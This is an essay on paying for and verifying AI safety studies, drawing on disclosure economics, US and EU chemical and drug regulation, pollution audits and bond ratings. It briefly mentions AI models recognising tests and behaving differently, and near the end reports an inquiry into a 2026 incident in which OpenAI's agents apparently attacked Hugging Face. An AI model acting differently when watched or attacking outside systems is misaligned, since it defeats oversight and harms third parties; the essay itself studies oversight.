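A developer that pays for its own study usually controls the results as well. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and separate work by the economist Paul Milgrom the same year explain why customers might still learn the truth even if no law requires publication.

Suppose five developers have tested their systems and found a 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 30% chance of serious harm. If they all stay silent, customers assume the average, which is 10%. The developer at 1% publishes its result to stand out. The average of the other four is 12.25%, so the developer at 2% publishes as well, and then the one at 5%. The developer at 12% benefited from silence when customers assumed 10%, but they now assume 21% for the remaining two, so it publishes too. Only the developer at 30% is left, and customers can infer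 from its silence that its result is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling.

Unravelling depends on customers knowing that every developer has a result. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that a silent firm may not have tested its product. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each of the five risk levels, and only one of each pair has run the test, but customers can't tell which. The tested developers at 12% and below still publish, but the one at 30% can stay silent and be mistaken for one of the five that never tested. Customers would then estimate its risk at 13%, the average for the silent group, instead of 30%.

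People may also trust silence more than they should. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Customers of AI companies will get little feedback about dangers that rarely materialise.

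Even well-informed customers may keep buying a dangerous product if the danger falls on somebody else. A business that uses an AI system to write software has little to fear from a criminal who uses the same system to attack a hospital, so it might stay a customer even after reading the worst test results. Unravelling, in which sellers disclose their results because buyers would assume the worst from silence, therefore works better for faults that hurt the user than for dangers to the public.

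If a regulator or challenger pays for the study, it can insist on receiving the results, so the developer can't keep them to itself. If the developer pays, a public register of tests would at least show who has run them. A developer that had registered a study and published nothing could hardly claim to have no results.

### Choosing not to know

Lawmakers could instead require developers to publish whatever they find. The risk is that developers would then avoid looking.

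Economists disagree about whether sellers should have to disclose what they know. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that compulsory disclosure is desirable for sellers, and that only buyers may need to be allowed to stay silent. In that model, voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on acquiring information. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* replies that sellers often know more about their goods than buyers do even before they investigate. In that case, compulsory disclosure is no longer ideal, and voluntary disclosure can sometimes be better. This seems to fit AI developers more closely, since they have watched their systems through months of training.

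Polinsky and Shavell study firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. This information is worth more to firms if they may keep bad results to themselves, so more of them investigate than when disclosure is compulsory. Compulsory disclosure gives customers all the information that firms have, but firms gather less of it, so either rule can be better for society.

The running example shows the effect when no regulator can block the release. Suppose that a published finding of safety would attract cautious customers and add $150 million to profit, while a published finding of danger would end the release and lose the developer $2 billion. Suppose also that silence causes no loss of trust. If the developer may keep quiet, the study brings in an expected $135 million for $20 million, so the developer pays for it. If it must publish, the study also carries a 10% chance of the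 $2 billion loss and would leave the developer $85 million worse off on average, so it doesn't test.

The prospect of more voluntary testing isn't a good reason to let developers keep quiet about serious dangers. A developer that cares only about profit would learn that its system was unsafe and release it anyway, so the testing would prevent no harm. Polinsky and Shavell's case for voluntary disclosure is that more good news reaches customers and helps them choose. That may be worth having for ordinary products, but it would hardly make up for $10 billion of harm. Private testing does have some safety value when developers fix the problems they find, and a law that discouraged testing would lose that benefit.

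Lawmakers can avoid the dilemma by requiring both the test and the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if governments could regulate testing perfectly, they should also make firms disclose the results, because firms could no longer choose to stay ignorant. In the running example, that would secure the study's $780 million net gain, provided an unsafe system then stayed off the market.

Knowing which tests to require is difficult. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test the brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists fire, but not whether its smoke is poisonous. AI regulators would probably leave larger gaps, since AI systems change much faster than bicycles. A developer required to run ten listed tests could still avoid an eleventh that worried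 it. The duty to test therefore needs to include a general requirement, such as investigating any danger the developer has reason to suspect.

Liability for harm might also encourage testing. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Polinsky and Shavell find that disclosure rules then make no difference, since customers know the firm will compensate them. In the running example, a developer that had to pay for the full $10 billion of harm would expect to earn $1 billion by releasing its system untested, and $1.78 billion by testing it first and releasing it only if it proved safe. The study would be worth $780 million to the developer, the same as it is worth to society. But this works only if the developer could pay $10 billion and the victims could prove that its system had harmed them.

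### One investigator or two opponents

A decision-maker that doesn't trust the developer to look for bad news could pay a neutral body to look for both good and bad news. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that paying two opponents instead can produce more evidence.

Suppose the decision-maker can't see how hard an investigator worked and can only reward it according to the decision that follows. For an AI system on limited release, evidence of safety would lead to a full release, and evidence of danger to a withdrawal. If the investigator finds both, the two cancel out and the limited release continues, just as it would if the investigator had done nothing. An investigator that has already found evidence on one side therefore has a reason not to look for evidence on the other.

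Paying a neutral investigator to search both sides can be expensive, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that searching each side costs $20 million and finds strong evidence 30% of the time, and that the investigator earns a bonus only if it changes the decision. Searching one side gives it a 30% chance of the bonus. Searching both gives it a 42% chance, because the decision changes only when exactly one search succeeds. The second search adds just 12 percentage points, so the bonus must be about $167 million to justify the extra $20 million. Since the investigator earns that bonus 42% of the time, the average cost is $70 million.

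An alternative is to have one advocate look for evidence of safety and another for evidence of danger, and to give each a bonus if the decision goes its way. Each advocate wins when it finds evidence and its opponent doesn't, which happens 21% of the time. A bonus of about $95 million is enough to persuade each to search, at an average cost of $20 million per advocate, or $40 million in all. If each search succeeded half the time, a second search would not raise the neutral investigator's chance of a bonus, so no bonus of this kind, however large, would persuade it to look for both kinds of evidence.

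*Partisan Advocates* finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, even when the decision-maker can pay a neutral body for the evidence it finds instead of the decision it causes. The argument for partisan agents is weaker when investigators care about the answer. A public agency whose staff want to prevent accidents may search thoroughly for evidence on both sides in return for ordinary salaries. Advocates also have reason to exaggerate and to hide what hurts their case, so the decision-maker must be able to judge what they present.

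The larger problem for AI is that the two sides have such unequal resources. Advocates keep each other honest because each can uncover what the other leaves out, but in the running example the challenger may be unable to afford its $120 million study. If only the developer searches, it wins with evidence of safety 30% of the time instead of 21%. The extra nine points are all cases in which a challenger with enough money would have found strong evidence of danger. A decision-maker who took the challenger's silence as a sign of safety would be making a serious mistake, because the challenger may never have looked.

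A contest between a rich developer and an unfunded challenger can therefore be worse than an investigation by a moderately good neutral body. The contest becomes more attractive if somebody else pays the challenger or if the challenger's work becomes cheaper. Paying an outside team to write the kind of risk case that Buhl and colleagues mention could do both, though the team would need access to the developer's evidence.

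### Leaving the research to others

Developers may also do too little research into how to test AI systems, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Once someone publishes a reliable test, every developer can use it, and one company's use takes nothing away from another's. Economists call such a test a public good. Viviano and colleagues describe research in the same way, with the researcher bearing the costs of work whose benefits society shares.

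Suppose a new method would cost $60 million to develop and would cut the cost of a safety study from $20 million to $5 million. Five developers each expect to release two systems before the method goes out of date. The method would save them $150 million in total, but only $30 million each. No developer would pay the $60 million alone, and each would rather wait for another to do it. A regulator that had to pay for all ten studies at the same prices would keep the whole saving, so it would have good reason to fund the method.

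Placing the burden of persuasion on the developer gives it a reason to pay for a better test, but little reason to share it. The company might prefer to keep the method secret while its competitors wait for approval. Those competitors would then have to develop their own tests, and outsiders would find it harder to check whether the secret one worked.

Test results can spread in the same way. If one developer discovers that a common safeguard fails, every company that uses it learns something valuable without paying for the test. Polinsky and Shavell avoid this complication by assuming that each firm sells a different product. They note that if all the firms sold the same one, each would have to consider how its disclosures affected the others. AI developers often use similar training methods and safeguards, so one company's bad result may make customers and regulators doubt its competitors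 too. That makes the result more useful to the public, but gives the company that paid for it no extra income.

Cheaper tests would do less to discourage bluffing, since a $5 million study would deter an applicant with an unsafe system only if the wrong-pass rate were 0.25% or less. The regulator could restore the deterrent by charging a $15 million application fee, and spend the money on better tests. It could also make developers share the cost of tests they all rely on, as US pesticide law does when a later applicant uses an earlier applicant's data.

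## What happened when the burden moved in drugs, pesticides and chemicals

Governments have divided the burden of proof in several ways for products that can poison people. In 1962 the United States began requiring drug companies to prove more than before. For industrial chemicals, it left the burden largely with the regulator from 1976 to 2016, while the European Union put much of it on industry in 2007. The results show how much testing each arrangement produced and roughly what it cost.

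### Drugs: proving that they work

A 1938 US law required companies to get approval before selling a new drug, but approval depended only on safety. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not reject a drug within 60 days, the company could start selling it.

Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around the world. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, describes the main changes. Companies now had to submit scientific evidence that a drug was effective in addition to evidence that it was safe, and they paid for the extra trials. Before testing a drug on people, they had to give the FDA their plans and the results of animal tests. Congress also ended automatic approval after 60 days, so a drug now stayed off the market until the FDA approved it.

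Companies then introduced fewer new drugs, with the number falling from 233 in 1957–61 to 93 in 1962–66 and 76 in 1967–71. By one estimate, the cost of developing each new drug rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million between 1962 and 1972.

A 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman found that effective new drugs fell from an average of 43 a year in the decade before the 1962 law to 16 a year in the decade after, according to Econlib. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to model the number of new drugs based on measures of demand such as the number of prescriptions, then used the model to estimate how many would have appeared after 1962 without the law. Peltzman attributed the entire gap between that estimate and the actual number to the law.

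Grabowski and colleagues object that this method ignores everything else that could have reduced the number of new drugs. Researchers might already have made the easy discoveries. Thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious regardless of what Congress did. Safety tests had also become more sophisticated and expensive, and companies might have run them anyway to protect themselves from lawsuits.

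The FDA replied at first that the law had mainly kept out unimportant drugs. But most academic lists of important drugs also show a decline, and Peltzman found that both before and after 1962, fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective. The FDA later reviewed products it had approved on safety alone, however, and judged about 1,050 of 3,443 ineffective. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Peltzman looked at new chemical compounds, while the FDA's review included combinations and other products made from existing ones. Still, the review suggests that many companies had been selling products that didn't work, and that nobody had a duty to find out whether they worked.

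To separate the law's effect from the other causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain. British companies drew on the same science and had lived through the same scandal, but until 1971 they didn't have to prove formally that their drugs worked. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the other causes affected both countries equally, the US law accounts for the remaining factor of about two. More detailed versions of the calculation put the law's effect on the cost of each new drug at a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total increase.

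Grabowski and colleagues consider this an underestimate, because Britain also tightened its rules in 1963 and British companies had to meet US rules to sell in the US. But the comparison is weakened by having only two years of British data from before the change. It also measures only the law's cost, and doubling the cost per drug might be worthwhile if doctors learn which drugs work.

Requiring companies to prove that an AI system is safe would be more like the 1938 drug law than the 1962 one, which also required proof that a drug worked. Customers would still judge for themselves how useful the AI system is. Companies introduced about 47 new drugs a year in 1957–61, when they had to prove only safety to the FDA. So a duty to prove safety needn't stop innovation, although the 60-day limit on FDA review made that duty fairly light.

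### Chemicals: needing evidence to ask for evidence

Congress took a different approach to industrial chemicals in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its reviews in 1979. John Stephenson of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, told the Senate in *Chemical Regulation* (2006) that the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of those chemicals and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

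Companies had to test an existing chemical only if the EPA issued a rule requiring it. To issue one, the EPA had to show that the existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large amounts and people or the environment might have substantial exposure to it. For many chemicals, the EPA therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could require testing.

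Each rule took two to ten years to finish and could cost the agency hundreds of thousands of dollars. By 1990, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances*, the EPA had complete test data for just six chemicals. The EPA increased its efforts starting in 2009, but GAO's *Chemical Regulation* reports that by 2013 these had led it to require tests of only 34 chemicals. Companies then needed another two years or more to complete the tests.

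The companies paid for these tests once a rule was in place, so the EPA's main difficulty was winning the right to demand them. An AI law could create the same problem if it made developers pay for safety studies but let the regulator order one only after showing that a system may be dangerous. In the running example, the regulator might have to spend much of its $60 million on a study before it could order the developer to do a $20 million one.

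Before making a new chemical, a company had to give the EPA 90 days' notice and hand over any test data it already had, but it didn't have to run any tests. Stephenson reports that companies generally didn't test voluntarily. By not testing, they saved money and, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts, avoided learning anything bad that they would have had to disclose.

The EPA had to estimate the danger of a new chemical from chemicals with similar structures, a method that was sometimes inaccurate. It still acted to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new chemicals, compared with five existing chemicals or chemical groups. Although the two totals include measures of very different strength, the gap suggests that a regulator can act much more easily before a product has customers, factories and workers that depend on it.

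### The asbestos ruling

The EPA's burden of proof could be heavy even when the evidence of harm was strong, as it was for asbestos. The agency began work on a ban in 1979, and a panel it appointed reviewed more than 100 studies. In 1989 the EPA issued a staged ban on almost all products containing asbestos. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

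Companies challenged the EPA's asbestos ban in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), Judge Jerry Smith accepted that asbestos is toxic but sent the ban back to the agency. Courts start by presuming that an agency's rule is valid. But the 1976 law told the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection, so the agency had to justify choosing a ban over every milder measure.

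The EPA had compared a ban with no further action. Smith held that it should have considered the options in between, such as warning labels and stricter workplace rules, starting with the mildest and calculating the costs and benefits of each. He also faulted the agency for ignoring the dangers of asbestos substitutes, some of which were known to cause cancer.

Some of the court's objections concerned ordinary weaknesses in the EPA's case. The agency expected a ban on asbestos pipe to save about three lives and cost $128 million to $227 million. It argued that the ban would save more lives after 2000 but hadn't estimated how many, so it counted too few of the benefits. As Smith pointed out, a 20-year-old worker would still be at risk for more than 30 years after the EPA's calculations stopped.

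Rothschild (2024) writes that the EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the law as it then stood. The cost of studying every alternative and the risk of losing in court after another ten years of work probably discouraged it. Under the same rule, an AI regulator could block a system only after showing that warnings, user checks, monitoring and a limited release were all inadequate. If each of these four alternatives needed its own $60 million study, the regulator would spend $240 million before it could defend its decision.

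Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016 through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act (Manufacturing Dive). The EPA must now decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering the cost of controlling it, and can weigh cost only when choosing how to respond. It can order companies to run tests without first going through years of rulemaking. It must also decide whether a new chemical poses an unreasonable risk before a company starts making it. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported, 35 years after its first attempt at a ban.

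The new law gave the EPA more work than it could finish on time. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) finds that the agency had missed most of its deadlines since 2016 for new and existing chemicals, partly because of poor workforce planning. Manufacturers complained that the delays hurt their relations with customers, and some were working from EPA guidance written in 1997. When products need an agency's explicit approval instead of being approved by default, understaffing delays companies rather than exposing the public to unreviewed products. Companies then have a reason to lobby for a better-funded agency or for a weaker law.

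### No data, no market

People often summarise the European Union's rule on chemicals as "no data, no market". Under the REACH regulation, companies must register any chemical they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year. They submit information on its hazards and uses to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and larger tonnages require more information.

By the final deadline for existing chemicals in May 2018, 13,620 companies had submitted nearly 90,000 registrations covering 21,551 substances, according to CHEManager's *Last REACH Registration Period Completed*. The US law had led to required tests of fewer than 200 existing chemicals in almost 30 years. Registration doesn't always involve new tests, because companies can submit old data or argue that a test is unnecessary. But the difference is so large that the burden of production clearly matters a great deal.

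In 2003 the European Commission forecast that REACH would cost a total of €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion over 11 to 15 years. That works out to about €130,000 to €240,000 for each substance that companies eventually registered. ChemSec's *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* cites a far more alarming forecast, with a worst case in which Germany would lose 2.35 million jobs and more than a fifth of its production.

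The Commission's 2018 review concluded that the benefits justified the costs to business, as EEB's *Position paper on the REACH review 2018* (2019) records, but it acknowledged some uncertainty about what companies had spent. The benefits are even harder to establish, because the original forecast of €50 billion in health benefits over 30 years came from an illustrative scenario and many diseases take decades to appear.

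Many of the files that companies submitted were poor. The Food Packaging Forum reports that ECHA checked 1,952 registrations in the first ten years and found important safety information missing in the "vast majority". In 2017, ECHA asked for more information in 151 of 222 cases. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, at least for 2017, because ECHA mostly chose chemicals of potential concern that year.

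In a broader check, German government scientists examined 1,814 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest quantities. They found that 32% broke the rules and 31% complied, and they couldn't settle the rest without more work, according to EVISA (2018). For chemicals made or imported at 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year, Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, looked separately at each required type of data, such as whether a chemical damages genes or harms unborn children. On average, 45% of the entries complied, 24% did not, and 31% were too complex to decide.

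These chemicals mostly stayed on sale. ECHA confirms that a file is complete before registering a chemical, but it examines only a share of files in depth. The minimum share was 5% at first and rose to 20% in 2020. A company could therefore submit a weak file, keep selling and wait to see whether anyone asked for more.

In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, the Commission described REACH as shifting the burden of proof to industry. For most chemicals, it shifted the burden of producing evidence much more than the burden of persuasion. Authorities that want to restrict a registered chemical generally have to show that its risk is unacceptable. Companies have to justify continued use only for a short list of the most hazardous substances.

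The laws differ as much in what happens when the agency does nothing as in who has to supply the evidence:

| Law | Who had to produce evidence | Result if the agency did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 | Company, on safety | Company could sell the drug after 60 days |
| US drugs, 1962 | Company, on safety and effectiveness | Drug stayed off the market |
| Existing US chemicals, 1976 | EPA, before it could demand tests | Chemical stayed on the market |
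| New US chemicals, 1976 | Company, but only data it already had | Company could make the chemical after 90 days |
| New US chemicals, 2016 | Company, if the EPA ordered tests | Chemical stayed off the market |
| EU chemicals, 2007 | Company, with more data for larger amounts | Registered chemical stayed on the market |

An AI law would resemble REACH if it required developers to file a safety case but let them release the system unless the regulator objected. It would produce many safety cases, many of them probably weak.

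### Sharing the bill for a test

Several companies often sell the same chemical, so making each repeat the same tests would waste money and laboratory animals. But if later companies could use the first one's data for free, each would prefer to wait for another to pay for the tests.

US pesticide law deals with this by giving the company that pays for the data protection that weakens over time. For a new active ingredient, nobody else can rely on the company's data without permission for ten years. Later applicants can then use the data if they offer to pay compensation, a duty that lasts until 15 years after the company submitted the data. If the two sides can't agree on a price, an arbitrator sets it instead of the EPA. An applicant that refuses to pay can lose its right to sell the pesticide.

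The fair price for using another company's study is debatable. Suppose the first company spent $20 million on a study and a second now wants to use it. If they split the cost equally, the second would pay $10 million. That may be too little, because the first company took the risk that its product would fail, while the second is copying a success. If only half of such products win approval, the first company spends an average of $40 million on studies for every approval, and $10 million covers only a quarter of that. But a high price could keep out small competitors that would sell too little to recover it.

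REACH makes companies that register the same substance submit much of their data jointly. There are about four registrations per substance. The companies must share costs in a way that is fair, transparent and non-discriminatory, and each pays only for the information it needs to register its own tonnage, so a small importer can avoid paying for tests that only large producers need. Companies must also share existing studies on vertebrate animals instead of repeating them.

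### How far the comparison holds for AI

Cost sharing works for chemicals because a molecule is the same whoever makes it. AI models from different developers are different products, so evidence that one is safe is only weak evidence that another is. Cost sharing would suit companies that build products on the same model. If 50 companies shared a $20 million study of that model, each would pay $400,000 and then test only its own changes. Companies would still need to be careful about relying on the shared study, because small changes to a model can weaken its safeguards, just as the EPA's estimates could be wrong for chemicals with similar structures.

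A chemical also stays the same after testing, although its use may change. Stephenson found that a new chemical's production and uses could change substantially after the EPA's review, and that companies usually didn't have to update their estimates. AI developers change the product itself, sometimes every few weeks, and customers connect it to new tools. An AI law would need to specify which changes require a new study, or the evidence would soon apply only to versions no longer in use.

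Chemical regulators also have accepted test methods, so Oertel and colleagues could look for standard studies in each file. They still couldn't decide on almost a third of the entries. Reviewers of AI safety cases have far fewer agreed methods, so they should expect to leave more questions open, and the choice of default will matter more than it has for chemicals.

AI also lacks a good equivalent of a dose. Toxicologists can often measure how harm increases with exposure and set a limit well below the dangerous level, and REACH uses tonnage as a rough guide to how much testing a chemical needs. Regulators can count an AI system's users or the computing power used to train it, but neither number measures danger the way a dose does. One criminal with a capable system might do more harm than a million ordinary customers. AI models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently,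 which a chemical can't do.

An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to oversee than chemical regulators did. ECHA received files from more than 13,000 companies and could examine only some of them closely. A regulator responsible for a few leading AI developers could read every safety case in full, and could repeat ten studies a year for $600 million, at $60 million each. Developers would then gain much less from submitting a weak file, provided the regulator could also keep a system off the market while it waited for answers.

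## Paying outside verifiers without buying their verdict

Outside verifiers could check AI safety cases in depth without the regulator employing all the experts itself. But if the developer chooses and pays the verifier, the verifier may lose its next contract if it writes a damning report.

### What honesty costs the verifier

Suppose a verifier makes a $4 million profit on each study and hopes to do ten more for the same developer, for a total of $40 million. If reporting a serious danger carries a 50% chance of losing all that work, honest reporting lowers the verifier's expected profit by $20 million. If there is only a 5% chance of anyone discovering that it softened its findings, the penalty for doing so would have to exceed $400 million to make honesty more profitable. If somebody repeated one study in five and always spotted the softening, a penalty of just over $100 million would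 be enough. If another body assigned the verifier's future work regardless of what it reported, the verifier would not lose any of that profit by reporting the danger.

A legal ban on fees that depend on the result would leave most of the pressure to give a favorable verdict in place, because the verifier fears losing the next contract more than losing the current fee.

A developer can mislead people by quietly hiring several honest verifiers and publishing only the most favourable report, just as it could by rerunning a test until it passes. If each verifier has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe system, hiring five gives the developer a 41% chance of getting at least one pass.

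Income from other work can create the same conflict. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed in the early 2000s. AI evaluators might face a similar conflict if they own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope to work there again.

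### Five ways to arrange it

The party that pays a verifier need not choose it, decide what it examines or control its report. Five arrangements divide these powers differently, though the details vary from one contract to the next:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who sees the full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | Developer | Developer | Developer and verifier, by contract | Developer, and anyone it allows |
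| Pooled funding | The fund | Several developers | The fund | The fund and the developer |
| Government contract | Government agency | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Government agency | Government agency, and usually the developer |
| Philanthropy | Donors, by deciding whom to support | Donors | Verifier, within the access it can get | Anyone, if the verifier publishes |
| Unpaid work with free access | Developer, by deciding whom to let in | Verifier's own funders, with computing from the developer | Developer and verifier, by agreement | Developer first, then the public after any redactions |

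*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares similar options for designing the tests. A government institute is independent of the companies and can use classified information, but it is expensive and does little to help other evaluators get started. Hiring outside experts to work with the institute adds specialist skills but requires more coordination. Grants let evaluators try new methods and repeat each other's work, but give the government less control over quality. Developers have the expertise and can do the work cheaply, but have a conflict of interest. Thurnherr and colleagues see a case for making developers pay most of the cost, since they gain most from advanced AI, but consider it riskier to let them do the evaluating.

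Governments can build considerable expertise. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. But a government may have its own reasons to want good results, such as hoping that its country's companies will lead the field. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends publicly funded testing institutes that are legally insulated from the companies they test. These institutes would need to pay leading experts well, since they could work elsewhere.

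### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence on how these choices affect honesty. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and may lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

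Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator, starting in 2009. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups of roughly equal size. One group kept the existing system, and the other got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
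- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured the pollution again for a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

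Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked more believable. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. On average, auditors under the old system understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations, and the new system removed 50% to 70% of that error.

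In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from picking better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change needed the others. Without repeat measurements, a plant could secretly pay its auditor to lie, however high the official fee. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with repeat measurements. And an assigned auditor on the old fee could hardly afford to do the work. Results from the second year suggest that paying for accuracy helped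 in its own right, but the researchers didn't assign those payments at random.

The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that pooled payment alone makes auditors honest. The researchers also raised the money for the central fund, so the experiment didn't test whether plants would accept a levy or try to influence a fund that depended on their contributions.

Repeating some of the work should be affordable for AI. At the running example's prices, repeating one $20 million study in five would add an average of $4 million per study. Working out which verifier was right would be harder. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods as the auditors, so a large difference pointed to a bad audit. A second verifier could catch invented or careless results by rerunning the first one's tests on the same version of an AI model. It would have more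 trouble showing that the first verifier had deliberately avoided the most worrying tests, because experts disagree about which tests a safety study should include.

The Gujarat regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. If nobody can act on a bad report about an AI system, developers have less reason to improve their systems in response to more honest reporting.

### Bond ratings before and after the switch

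Evidence from bond ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. A bond's rating is an estimate of how likely the borrower is to repay. The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's already charged issuers.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterward, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bond's credit quality was lower.

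Moody's is a useful comparison because a change in the economy should have affected both agencies' ratings. The pattern among bonds also makes it hard to attribute the result to a general change in S&P's methods. But the switch made issuers S&P's customers, whose future business it would want to keep, and the study can't separate the effect of that relationship from the effect of the fee. A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate either, because S&P may have been too strict before.

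Duflo and colleagues cite a similar study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Together with the S&P study, this suggests that relying on a large, regular client threatens a verifier's honesty more than taking a one-off fee does.

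### Who checks AI systems now

Developers run most of the evaluations they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 75 public system cards, in which developers describe a model and its test results. It traces each evaluation to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplied much of the funding.

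These counts are a poor measure of quality, since a quick test and a study lasting months each count as one evaluation. They also depend on what developers and funders choose to disclose. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them. Reliance on a few funders is worrying even if none of them interferes, because a change in one large donor's priorities could cause several evaluators to lose support at once.

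METR has some of the strictest rules on money. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with a small part from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It charges developers nothing and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. An earlier policy, which Barnes described in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, excluded only senior decision-makers at the companies and kept employee donations below half of METR's funding. METR does accept free computing from developers, which it uses for research as well as evaluations.

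An inquiry at OpenAI in August 2026 put these rules into practice. It concerned a July incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI, METR and another outside research group published their findings on 26 August, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The terms of METR's work appear in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026):

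- **Funding:** METR took no payment from OpenAI.
- **Access and time:** Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days.
- **Scope:** They looked mostly at one week in July. The inquiry left out earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem.
- **Redactions:** METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions.

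This inquiry used the free OpenAI services mentioned earlier, worth about $400,000. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigators spent these credits on a model from the same family as one involved in the incident. They therefore relied on OpenAI for both the evidence and a tool to analyse it. A verifier in that position should at least check some of the results with another company's model, if the confidentiality terms allow it.

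Free computing creates a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, since it doesn't pay anyone's salary. But METR is small enough for it to matter. Ten inquiries like this one a year would use $4 million of computing, more than a quarter of the $15 million that METR told donors its three main lines of work could use in 2026. If METR had to buy the computing itself, it could investigate fewer incidents.

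The statement on redactions is a simple safeguard that other verifiers could copy. Readers can learn from it whether the missing passages would have changed the conclusions, without seeing the passages themselves. They still have to trust the verifier's judgement, but not the developer's.

Anthropic has since given six METR staff employee-like access, and they work in its offices with company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. However, it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). How independent they are therefore depends on how Anthropic defines "sensitive". A clear dispute procedure would help, perhaps with a third party who could read the removed findings.

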